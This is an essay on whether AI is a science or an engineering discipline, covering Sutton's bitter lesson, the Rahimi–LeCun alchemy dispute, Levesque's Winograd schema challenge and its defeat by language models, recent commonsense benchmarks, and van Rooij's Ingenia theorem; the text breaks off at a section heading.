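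In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's Article* (Grosz, 2019), Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed that many people had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made the distinction in the title of his comment, *Artificial Intelligence versus Intelligence Engineering* (Welling, 2019). Jordan himself said he did not think of the matter as science versus engineering in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson.

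The discipline Jordan proposed would have plenty of theory about data, decisions and markets. He imagined Martian computer scientists looking at Earth for something intelligent to copy. They would notice human brains but have great difficulty working out the principles behind them. They would also notice the markets that bring food into a city every day with nobody in charge, and economists already know a good deal about how those work. So a person can think AI is engineering and still want explanations, as long as they explain the system people are building.

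### The bitter lesson

Lighthill was pessimistic about general programs because he observed that only detailed human knowledge made programs work. The best-known recent argument for the engineering view, Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), rests on nearly the opposite observation. Sutton, a pioneer of methods by which machines learn from rewards, looked back over seventy years of research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject.

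His evidence is a series of cases in which programs that relied on computation beat programs built on human knowledge. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did more computing. Frederick Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM, reportedly joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. In chess, programs designed to capture human understanding lost to programs that used massive search. Search also won in Go twenty years later, once programs could also learn by playing against themselves.

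The reason is mostly the falling price of computing. Suppose a researcher builds in a piece of knowledge that makes a program as good as a plain one with four times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, the plain program catches up in four years. The researcher can publish the result in the meantime, but the built-in knowledge may later make the program harder to scale. Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) argues that people are reluctant to learn the lesson partly because they enjoy building in what they know. Some readers of that article went further and expected AI systems to invent much of the next generation of algorithms, so that even the general methods would need less human design.

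There is a good deal of evidence against the lesson as a universal rule. In his notes on it, Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who works on problems that are almost hopeless for ordinary trained networks but become solvable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics (changes, such as a rotation, that leave the laws the same). Danilo Rezende, then at DeepMind, added protein folding and computer graphics as examples and suggested that the lesson applies more where people know less about the subject. In a reply to Sutton, Welling similarly argued that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when there isn't enough data for a network to find the patterns for itself.

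In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that language models, which might seem to be the bitter lesson's greatest success, may owe that success to the scale of their human-written training data as well as to computing power. If computing were enough, she asks, why do developers also have to scale up the data and adjust its mixture to suit the benchmarks? She also quotes Sutton, who said in September 2025 that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

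These objections weaken Sutton's rule more than they weaken the view that AI is engineering. The physicists were helped by knowledge of physics, and the training text contains knowledge of everything people write about, but neither case required anyone to build in a theory of how minds work. The essay's last claim, however, is about minds. Sutton held that their contents are hopelessly complex and that researchers should build in only search and learning, the methods that can discover such complexity. If he is right, researchers with the scientific aim can still try to explain how a system learns, but they will never have a tidy list of what it knows.

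### Results that need no explanation

Mathematics now provides the best evidence that people can build systems that do very difficult intellectual work without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The same month the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). OpenAI then settled how many steps it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual method, from 1965, takes about n log n steps for n numbers, but *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas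 Maier, December 2026) reports that the true figure in the standard model of such computations is about n times the square root of log n.

Maier and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson report in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean, a program that checks a proof line by line, has confirmed the last two results. Lean's check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so mathematicians can accept the theorem without knowing how the system found it. McCarthy would have noticed that they learn why the theorem is true but nothing about the search that produced the proof, so they can find out which other problems the system can solve only by trying them.

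Few tasks are so easy to check. A doctor, for example, cannot use Lean to verify a diagnosis. Rogers points out that a model's usefulness depends on how well it suits the application, how easily people can spot its errors, how serious and frequent those errors are, and what human oversight costs. In Jordan's ultrasound case, the 1 in 20 figure came from a proper study but became unreliable when the equipment changed. People may not need an explanation if they can easily check every result, but they take a risk when they have to trust a system in untested conditions.

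### Alchemy and the steam engine

Two leading researchers argued about that risk in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google won a prize at the field's largest conference for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier, and said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had advanced metalworking, dyes and glass, but they also believed they could turn lead into gold, and chemists had to discard much of their theory. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care. He described engineers whose network had stopped training properly because somebody had changed how the software rounded numbers.

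Another of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a network. Its inventors said it worked because it kept each layer's inputs from shifting during training, and other researchers repeated this as fact. Rahimi wanted to see the evidence. The next year, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2018) added noise that made the inputs shift more, and the networks still trained about as well, which showed that the accepted explanation was wrong even though the technique worked.

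Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied within a day or so that the word "alchemy" was insulting and wrong. He wrote that working devices have nearly always come before their theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He compared blaming the field for lacking a theory to blaming James Watt for not being Carnot. He argued that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. LeCun also thought the same attitude as Rahimi's had done harm before, by leading researchers to give up neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would work.

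The history of the steam engine supports LeCun on the order of events. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. But Newcomen's engine relied on the weight of the atmosphere to push a piston into a partial vacuum, which experimenters had shown it could do in the previous century. Watt had no thermodynamics, but he improved the engine by correctly explaining why it wasted steam, not by blind trial. While repairing a small model of it in Glasgow, he found that it used several times more steam than the cylinder could hold, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and fresh steam had to reheat it. He therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which cut fuel use by well over half.

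Carnot's theory then gave engineers something that no amount of tinkering could have given them, which was a limit. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and condenses it at 30 °C (303 kelvin) can never convert more than about 19 per cent. Watt's engines managed a few per cent, so there was room for improvement, and the formula shows that hotter steam would make more. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

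Meanwhile, boilers kept exploding. In the 1830s the American government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why, and its experiments ruled out several popular explanations. LeCun's rule also has exceptions. Physicists predicted and detected radio waves before anyone built a radio, and worked out how uranium splits before anyone built a reactor. The precedent therefore supports building first, but not leaving out the theory. LeCun himself agreed that the field needed a better understanding of its methods, but he disagreed with Rahimi about whether to scold people for not having it yet.

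### Whether psychology is engineering too

Marvin Minsky doubted the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that explaining a mind and building a machine are different kinds of work. At a debate at Tufts University in March 1978, the linguist Noam Chomsky said he could see only two interesting possibilities for psychology. It might turn out like physics, with a few deep laws, or have no laws at all, in which case people would do better to read novels. Dennett (1988), in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Minsky, who was in the audience, offered a third possibility, that "psychology could turn out to be like engineering".

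The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Minsky was right, and argued from evolution. Natural selection patches whatever is already there, so a brain is likely to be a collection of gadgets, some elegant and some makeshift. People find out how such a thing works by reverse engineering it, not by looking for its equations. They ask what each part is for, what resources it uses and what would have happened with a part that used fewer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that if intelligence is just "one damned thing after another", the number of things might be astronomical and nobody would ever get through them. Dennett replied that this was only the worst case, and that biologists find a mixture of elegance and improvisation everywhere else in nature.

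Dennett also gave an example of what people can learn by building intelligent machines. For over two thousand years, philosophers had discussed what it is to know something, and Plato had compared knowledge to birds kept in an aviary. Hardly anyone had asked how a person finds the right piece of knowledge at the right moment. AI researchers had to ask, because a robot approaching a cliff must pick out the few relevant facts from everything it has stored in time to stop. They called this the frame problem, and Dennett considered it AI's best contribution to philosophy.

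If Dennett is right, engineers have the skills that a science of the mind needs. That removes one reason for keeping the two kinds of work apart, but their aims still differ. A reverse engineer wants to know why a thing works, so a team that has a working translator and does not care why it works is not doing reverse engineering.

### Whether AI is one subject

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a single name for the assorted problems in their Dartmouth proposal, one that would appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. People now apply the name to programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender holds that these are separate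 systems, each built for its own purpose, and that calling them all AI gives the impression of one thing that can learn anything.

Bender accepts that the name also refers to a research field, with its own conferences and journals, which has gone in and out of fashion. When it was out of fashion, researchers kept working on speech or vision but often dropped the name. This was roughly the break-up Lighthill predicted, although it did not last. Her position also helps the engineers, since nobody expects a single theory to cover bridges, dyes and radios. It is less helpful to Jordan, whose new discipline would need principles that many of these systems share.

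Bender's claim that the systems are separate is weaker now than it would have been ten years ago, because one language model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. But many things that people call AI are still as different from one another as she says, and the lack of an explanation matters more for some than for others. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Bender's list also includes programs that claim to predict from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal, and a police officer who uses one has no comparable way to check its answer.

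## Levesque's argument that the scientific aim is neglected, and the Winograd schema test

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks AI researchers have come to care whether programs give good answers and not how they find them. He argued this in 2013, in a lecture accepting the Research Excellence award of the main international AI conference, and published it the next year as *On Our Best Behaviour* (Levesque, 2014). He maintained that AI is a science that studies intelligent behaviour in computational terms, but that its technology gets all the attention.

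Levesque contrasted two questions about X, where X is any piece of intelligent behaviour, such as following a story. The scientific question is how something physical, such as a person, can do X. The engineering question is whether anyone can build a computer system that does something "vaguely X-ish". A program that answers most customers' questions about train times does something vaguely like understanding English, and it may serve the railway well. But it does not explain how a passenger who hears that the buffet car is closed works out that they should buy a sandwich on the platform.

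Marshall's *Back To The Real AI*, a review of Levesque's 2017 book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, reports that Levesque considers current engineering-oriented research useful and legitimate. He regrets that it has replaced the older project, which he calls Real AI, when the two could have continued side by side. He thinks the field largely dropped Real AI in the 1990s, mainly because there was little demand for machines with common sense.

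### Studying behaviour, whoever produces it

Levesque wants the science of AI to study the understanding of language, and to leave the study of people who understand it to other sciences. He doubts that those sciences can explain common sense, because psychologists would have to account for everything their subjects remember, believe and want. He thinks this difficulty is why psychologists' firmest results concern snap reactions.

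Levesque bases his argument about neuroscience on programming. A programmer writes a line that multiplies two numbers, and another program translates it into instructions for the chip. After translation, the multiplication may consist of many small operations, one number may be spread across several components, and one component may help to represent several numbers. Levesque argues that someone who had only the translated version might never recover the original line. Programmers do recover parts of translated programs, given good tools and a lot of patience, so his claim is too strong. But they know what each of the chip's instructions means, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

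Some philosophers think behaviour is the wrong thing to study. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules, and concluded that someone could behave as if he understood the language without understanding it. Levesque replied with an easier task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every possible sum would need 10^200 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A few pages explaining how to add would be enough, but anyone who memorised them would then be able to add. Levesque saw no reason to expect conversation in Chinese to be different.

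This shows that nobody can produce all of a complicated behaviour by looking up the answers. Many methods lie between a lookup table and real ability, though, and Levesque worried about the ones that get most answers right.

### The crocodile question

Levesque's example was the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" Hardly anyone has considered it before, yet people answer at once. If asked why, they can explain that a steeplechase is a race over fences and ditches and that a crocodile's legs are too short for jumping.

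A program can correctly answer the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" by searching a large store of text for evidence that crocodiles run steeplechases and answering no when it finds none. Levesque called shortcuts like this cheap tricks. The trick fails for a gazelle, which could probably manage the fences, because nobody has written about gazelles in steeplechases either. The program would still get full marks on a test that asked only about unsuitable animals.

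Levesque thought some people wrongly concluded from such cases that intelligence must itself be a bag of tricks, and others that behaviour is too weak a guide to intelligence. He held that researchers should instead study the behaviour more closely and find out what it depends on. For example, asking about the gazelle as well as the crocodile exposes the trick while still relying only on behaviour.

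Levesque disliked the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, for a similar reason. A contestant can do well by joking and changing the subject, and it also has to deceive the judge. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, point out that a machine with no body must lie if the judge asks how tall it is.

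### XYZZY, and what one example can show

To find out what an answer depends on, Levesque proposed a thought experiment. It starts from this sentence:

The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam.

Levesque considers the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." Asked what was made of styrofoam, people say the table. If "styrofoam" is replaced with "steel", they say the ball. If it is replaced with "XYZZY", a word nobody has met before, they can only guess. Levesque then gives facts about XYZZY one at a time: it is a trademarked product, it is usually white but also comes in green and blue, it is 98 per cent air, and a Swedish inventor discovered it. Only the fact about air lets people answer without guessing. Levesque concludes that people give the right answer for styrofoam because they already know something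 like that fact about it.

An engineer might ask whether a program could do nearly as well without the knowledge, since few sentences depend on the properties of styrofoam. Levesque thought that a scientist could learn something important about what people can do from even one example, however statistically insignificant. If the aim is to explain how a feat is possible, one clear case needs explaining, just as we would want to explain how one person can memorise a shuffled pack of cards even if nobody else can.

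The XYZZY thought experiment shows that people's answers depend on knowledge, but not what form that knowledge takes or that a machine must work as people do. Levesque had said that it does not matter who produces the behaviour, so he could not rule out a machine that knew about styrofoam in a quite different way. The thought experiment applies equally well to machines, and researchers can run a version of it on a language model by inventing a material.

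In his 2017 book, Levesque gave engineers their own reason to worry about rare cases. In the extract that *Nautilus* printed as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, he described an engineering strategy of handling the most common cases first and refining the system until it copes with, say, 99.9 per cent of cases. He then imagined someone estimating the average of a trillion numbers by sampling.

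Someone estimates the average of a large collection of numbers by sampling it. The first ten numbers average 100. About one number in a thousand is a million, which raises the average to roughly 1,000. After a million samples a 10 billion turns up, and the estimate rises to about 10,000, where it stays for a billion samples. The true average is 100,000, because a thousand of the numbers are around 100 trillion each. If each number were a forecast of yearly deaths from a new technology, meant to replace one that kills 36,000 people a year, the sampler would approve it even though the true average is almost three times that toll.

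Levesque believed that people survive such surprises by using background knowledge. Marshall repeats his example of a driver who has never practised for a blizzard that hides the road, but remembers a news story about someone who got through one. The arithmetic shows that experience of common cases can mislead, but not that background knowledge solves the problem. The sampler would have needed someone to tell him about the thousand huge numbers, and background knowledge can also leave out the event that matters.

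### McCarthy's knowledge base and its two hurdles

Levesque's proposal for how a system could use knowledge came from John McCarthy. In his 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy described a program he called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by deducing their consequences. His example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program's facts include that the desk and the car are both at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that people can walk around at home, and that they can drive around the county. It deduces that walking to the car and then driving will get the person to the airport, so the first step is to walk to the car.

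The name came from how people would improve the program. They would tell it something new, such as that the car was at the garage, without needing to rewrite it or know how it worked. McCarthy said a program had common sense if it could deduce for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it was told and what it already knew.

Levesque's general version stores symbolic statements in a knowledge base and uses procedures to derive new ones, including some about what to do next. The underlying hypothesis is that an outsider can read the stored structures as the system's beliefs, and that these structures cause its behaviour. Marshall, following the book, credits this hypothesis to Brian Smith. Newell and Simon had made a similar claim about symbols in general. Levesque presented his version as a working hypothesis and named two serious hurdles.

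Language is a hurdle because people learn most of what they know by listening and reading, but seem to need a great deal of knowledge to understand what they hear and read. A machine that needs this knowledge before it can read therefore cannot get it by reading. Levesque suggested starting with a simple knowledge base that could make sense of simple language, using that language to build a slightly richer knowledge base, and repeating the process.

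Reasoning is a hurdle because even a small child's knowledge involves causes, things that might have happened, and what other people believe and want. Logicians can write all this down, but drawing conclusions from it seems to take far too much computing. Levesque recommended studying methods that do more than look up facts but less than full logical deduction.

Logic has other problems. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a system with two conflicting beliefs could conclude anything. People also reach conclusions that do not strictly follow, such as that a lemon they have not seen is yellow. The amount of knowledge required is also daunting. In *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*, Bennett analyzed one famous sentence of the kind Levesque had in mind and judged that resolving it takes a rich scheme of categories, detailed common-sense knowledge and special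 methods of inference.

Levesque thought researchers had avoided these problems in favour of easier ones. He also accused them of "serial silver bulletism", the tendency to believe that some method will solve AI and that all earlier hopes of that kind were naive. His list of past favourites included automated theorem proving, expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) and robots that react directly to their surroundings, and ended with learning from large amounts of data. The list is a fair history of fashions, though it could also include the knowledge base, the favourite of the 1970s. It has done badly as a forecast, because learning from data has now lasted much longer than Levesque's diagnosis would suggest.

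### Winograd schemas

Levesque wanted a test that would reward knowledge and expose tricks. He found the idea in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding, which contains a sentence about city councilmen who refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "feared" becomes "advocated", then "they" means the demonstrators. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, defined a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous reference that people resolve in opposite ways. The best-known example is Levesque's own:

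The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.

In the Winograd schema "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People understand either sentence without noticing that "it" could refer to either object.

In the test, the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun, here the suitcase, will be right about "small" and wrong about "large", and will score about half over many pairs. So will a program that relies on any other clue the two sentences share, such as word order, grammar or which noun is more common. Only the changed word distinguishes the sentences, so a program has to use that word to do better than chance.

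Pairing the sentences does not remove clues that come from the changed word itself. In one example, a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. A program can get both sentences right if its data show that "racing car" and "fast" occur together. The designers had to remove such examples by hand. They also excluded sentences in which one reading is absurd, such as one where women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, or carcinogenic.

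Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, explained in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015) that the paired format mainly helps the test's designers. The contestant sees only a list of hard pronouns to resolve, while the pairs let the examiner be fairly sure that easy methods will fail. Davis wrote most of the schemas, at a steady three an hour, and they draw on many kinds of knowledge. In one, somebody has put a sack of potatoes above a bag of flour, "so it had to be moved first". In another, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie behaves as though it never happened, and "he" is either hurt or ungrateful, depending on the version.

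Levesque suggested a marking scheme that punishes guessing. The grade is

max(0, N − k × Wrong) ÷ N

where N is the number of questions, Wrong is the number of wrong answers, and k sets the penalty. With N = 25 and k = 5, a contestant with two errors gets (25 − 10) ÷ 25, or 0.6. With five errors the grade is zero. A program that tosses a coin will make twelve or thirteen errors on average, and has only about one chance in 2,200 of scoring anything at all.

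### How the challenge fell

The speech technology company Nuance offered 25,000 dollars for a program that did about as well on the test as people, who score between 92 and 96 per cent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016. Six programs tried to resolve sixty ambiguous pronouns from books and newspapers, an easier set that the organisers used as a qualifying round. The best program got 58 per cent right. Most of the other contestants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

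The following year, language models given extra training on pronoun problems passed the test. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent on 273 of the original sentences, and in November Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1 per cent. Under Levesque's marking scheme, the November result scores only about 0.5, against 0.6 to 0.8 for people, but the challenge was widely considered nearly over.

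Some people had expected this outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis by email that the challenge would produce "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said the same year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the problem.

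Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the challenge's designers, agree with the critics that solving Winograd schemas does not amount to common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. They found several faults in the test. Other researchers had shown that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of these, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs to be either repaired or removed, and the word "repaired" is associated with roofs rather than trees. Many of the sentences had been on the web since 2011, so they could have been in a network's training data. The schemas also covered few areas of life, with hardly anything on ethics, handicrafts or what one person believes about another's beliefs.

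The designers had also rejected a safeguard suggested by several people, which was to have programs explain their answers. Davis objected in 2015 that this would make the test harder to mark, and that people are also poor at explaining their answers. Most people, if asked how they know the potatoes had to be moved first, will say that the potatoes were on top, so of course they had to be. He proposed instead mixing the schemas half and half with difficult pronouns from ordinary text. A program whose trick worked only on schemas would get the schemas right and guess the rest, scoring 75 per cent, so the pass mark could be 85.

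### How models do now

Language models no longer need special training to do well on such problems. Sakaguchi's team had replaced the original sentences with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by online workers. An algorithm had removed items with obvious statistical clues. People score 94 per cent on WinoGrande's test questions. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues gave a range of models three worked examples and then the test questions in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6, and GPT-5 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off 83.5. Leading companies have since released stronger models.

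The best scores have little room left to rise. While translating the 1,767 test questions, Ojastu and colleagues found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A reader who got every other question right and guessed on those 89 would score about 97.5 per cent.

High scores on old questions can also mislead. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, reworded WinoGrande problems so that the missing word came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. When they reworded a hundred of the original Winograd sentences in the same way, the score of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, fell from 88 per cent to 66. Those sentences had circulated widely online, and memorization explains some of that drop, but it does not explain the drop on WinoGrande. One public training collection contained only 1.7 per cent of the WinoGrande questions they checked, and models trained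 on it did not do significantly better on those questions. Rewording also changed how the researchers scored the answers, which may account for part of the lower scores. The models they tested are old and small by present standards.

A newer puzzle, which spread on social media in February 2026, is closer to the crocodile question. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post advised walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted that a model could also give the right answer for a bad reason. It might say "drive" because it has registered that the car must be there, or because it always recommends driving. Telling these apart requires a question where the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

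Li and colleagues wrote a hundred pairs of everyday questions like these, in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. They scored each model by how often it took the precaution when it was needed, minus how often it took the precaution when it wasn't. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 took the precaution every time it was needed, but also 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't, so it ranked first on ordinary accuracy and fourth on the paired score. GPT-5.4 took the precaution 92 per cent of the time when it was needed and 31 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88, about level with the human raters at 0.87. The raters' score is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which the raters agreed.

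They also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there however close the car wash is. In all seven models the preference for walking faded smoothly as the distance grew, as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car lowered that preference by roughly the same amount at every distance. Six of the models switched to driving only once the distance reached a threshold, which fell between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh got the question right because its preference for walking was low for any trip, even ten metres for a coffee.

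### A faulty test or a mistaken theory

The networks may have passed the Winograd schema test only because it was faulty and allowed shortcuts. If so, Levesque was right that the appearance of intelligence is easy to mistake for intelligence. But the networks may instead do what people do when they read such sentences, having picked up the necessary knowledge from text. In that case, he was wrong to hypothesize that the behaviour depends on a symbolic knowledge base that somebody has to start by hand.

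Kocijan and colleagues mostly favour the first explanation but concede part of the second, admitting that they had wrongly assumed a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do. Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, blame the theory more directly. The test's designers had held that only a system "thinking in the full-bodied sense" could pass. Browning and LeCun reply that pronouns looked like a good test of common sense only to people who already accepted the symbolic view of language and knowledge.

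In 2015, before the result was known, Davis wrote that a program that did well on hard pronouns in general would be an important achievement even if it used purely statistical methods, though he would be disappointed. He thought such methods were very unlikely to succeed, but added that if statistics were enough for pronouns, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence generally. In 2022 he and his co-authors drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because the programs that won in 2019 had been trained on pronoun problems and could do little else with whatever they had learned.

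Later models answer the same kind of question without special training, and they also write software and prove theorems. Kocijan and colleagues objected that a network might use the fact that large things do not fit into small containers only to resolve pronouns. That objection does not apply to a model that can also plan how to pack a van, or write the program for a robot that packs one. The faulty-test explanation fits the networks of 2019, but the mistaken-theory explanation is much better for the models of 2026, so Davis's 2015 prediction has held up better than his 2022 verdict.

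Current models also got past the hurdle of language in a way Levesque had not considered. They learned by predicting text and did not need a knowledge base to start reading. By then his emphasis had changed, and in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2022) argue that no number of common-sense facts is enough to give a system common sense, which needs a science of its own. The 2016 contest is poor evidence against hand-written knowledge, since the entrants had written so little of it. But after more than sixty years, nobody has built an advice taker with anything like the range of a language model.

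None of this refutes Levesque's complaint that the scientific question gets too little attention. If a trained network really does X, a physical system can do X without a hand-written knowledge base, but researchers would still have to find out how.

Several tests would help decide between the two explanations for a particular model. The examiner could give credit only when the model gets both halves of a pair right, so that a model that always prefers the same answer gets none. New sentences, kept off the internet, would remove the advantage of memory, and rewording them would catch a model that relies on familiar phrases. A harder test would check whether the model applies one fact, such as the one about containers, to questions about pronouns, packing and a story about moving house. The model should also change its answers to all three when told that the suitcase stretches. It would be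 hard to call a model's success a trick if it passed all these tests, but Hofstadter would have been right about a model that passed only the pronoun questions.

The car-wash results are mixed by this standard. Needing the car shifts the models' answers, so they do take the relevant fact into account, but in the seven open models the distance still affects the answer when the need for the car should settle it. On the hundred pairs, performance ranged from the human raters' level down to that of Llama 4 Scout, which took the unnecessary precaution 39 per cent of the time.

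## The view that AI should supply theories of cognition, not replicas

Some cognitive scientists think AI researchers should help explain human abilities instead of trying to copy them. A language model that resolved every English pronoun correctly, for example, would not show how people resolve them. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that AI should give cognitive science precise concepts, formal models, proofs and simulations. On this view, a theory of reasoning does not require an artificial reasoner, just as astronomers can explain orbits with equations and do not need to build a planet.

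Van Rooij and Guest accept that cognition is a form of computation. They object to what they call makeism, the belief that people can build a mind and that building one is enough, or even necessary, to explain it. They call systems trained to imitate people "decoys", which resemble minds from the outside but work differently. A psychologist who found that a chatbot overlooks the middle of a long document might draw a conclusion about human memory, when the cause is how the chatbot processes text.

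Van Rooij and colleagues blame makeism for the split between AI and psychology, which once overlapped. In 1983 Simon still counted finding out how people work as one of AI's two goals, and psychologists published their models in AI journals into the early 2000s. By 2006 the AI researcher Pat Langley was complaining that the community had come to think AI and psychology had little to offer each other. According to van Rooij and colleagues, early researchers expected to build minds, failed, and moved on. That can only be part of the explanation, because the chess programmers lost interest in psychology after succeeding without it.

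### Compact theories and working simulations

Marr had made a related distinction in a 1977 article, *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*. He thought some problems have a Type 1 theory, a compact answer to his top-level question of what a system computes and why. Addition, which his cash register performs, is an easy case. Other problems may have no compact theory, because many processes act at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. For these, researchers can offer only what Marr called a Type 2 theory, essentially a working simulation.

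Marr suggested protein folding as a problem that might have no compact theory. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and at each moment a few of the many forces within it determine what happens next. A simplified theory has to leave out some forces, and those may be decisive a moment later.

Marr preferred compact theories because each one has to be found only once. He also saw that researchers can never be sure whether a problem has such a theory. Someone may write a large, clumsy program that works and never discover that the problem had a simple theory.

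Engineers have since had a famous success with Marr's example, protein folding. In 2020 AlphaFold, a network trained by DeepMind, predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It predicted each shape from the protein's chain of amino acids without following the forces that fold the chain, so it gave biologists less than the simulation Marr had in mind, and they still want to know how the folding happens.

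Van Rooij and colleagues work in Marr's tradition, and their programme works only if human abilities have theories short enough for people to write down. If Minsky and Dennett were right that the mind is a collection of gadgets, some abilities may have no such theory, and a simulation might be the best anyone could achieve. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers cannot produce such a simulation, and they offer a mathematical proof of what they call the Ingenia theorem.

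### The ideal engineer

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions to make a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can freely draw any number of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and come from D, the true distribution of situations and what people do in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is computation, so a suitable program exists. They reason that if Ingenia cannot succeed, real engineers working with text from the internet cannot either.

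To turn this into mathematics, they write each situation s as a string of n ones and zeros, so that n measures how complex situations can be. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia can store a program of size K at most. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit such that, with probability at least δ(n),

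Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program, faced with a random situation, does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the chance that it would do so by picking behaviours at random. δ and ε can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n³.

This requirement is very weak. If 2 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit each situation, blind choice succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time. If situations are 100 digits long and the limit is 1/n³, a program that succeeds 0.2001 per cent of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method needs to produce such a program only once in a million attempts.

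### The reduction

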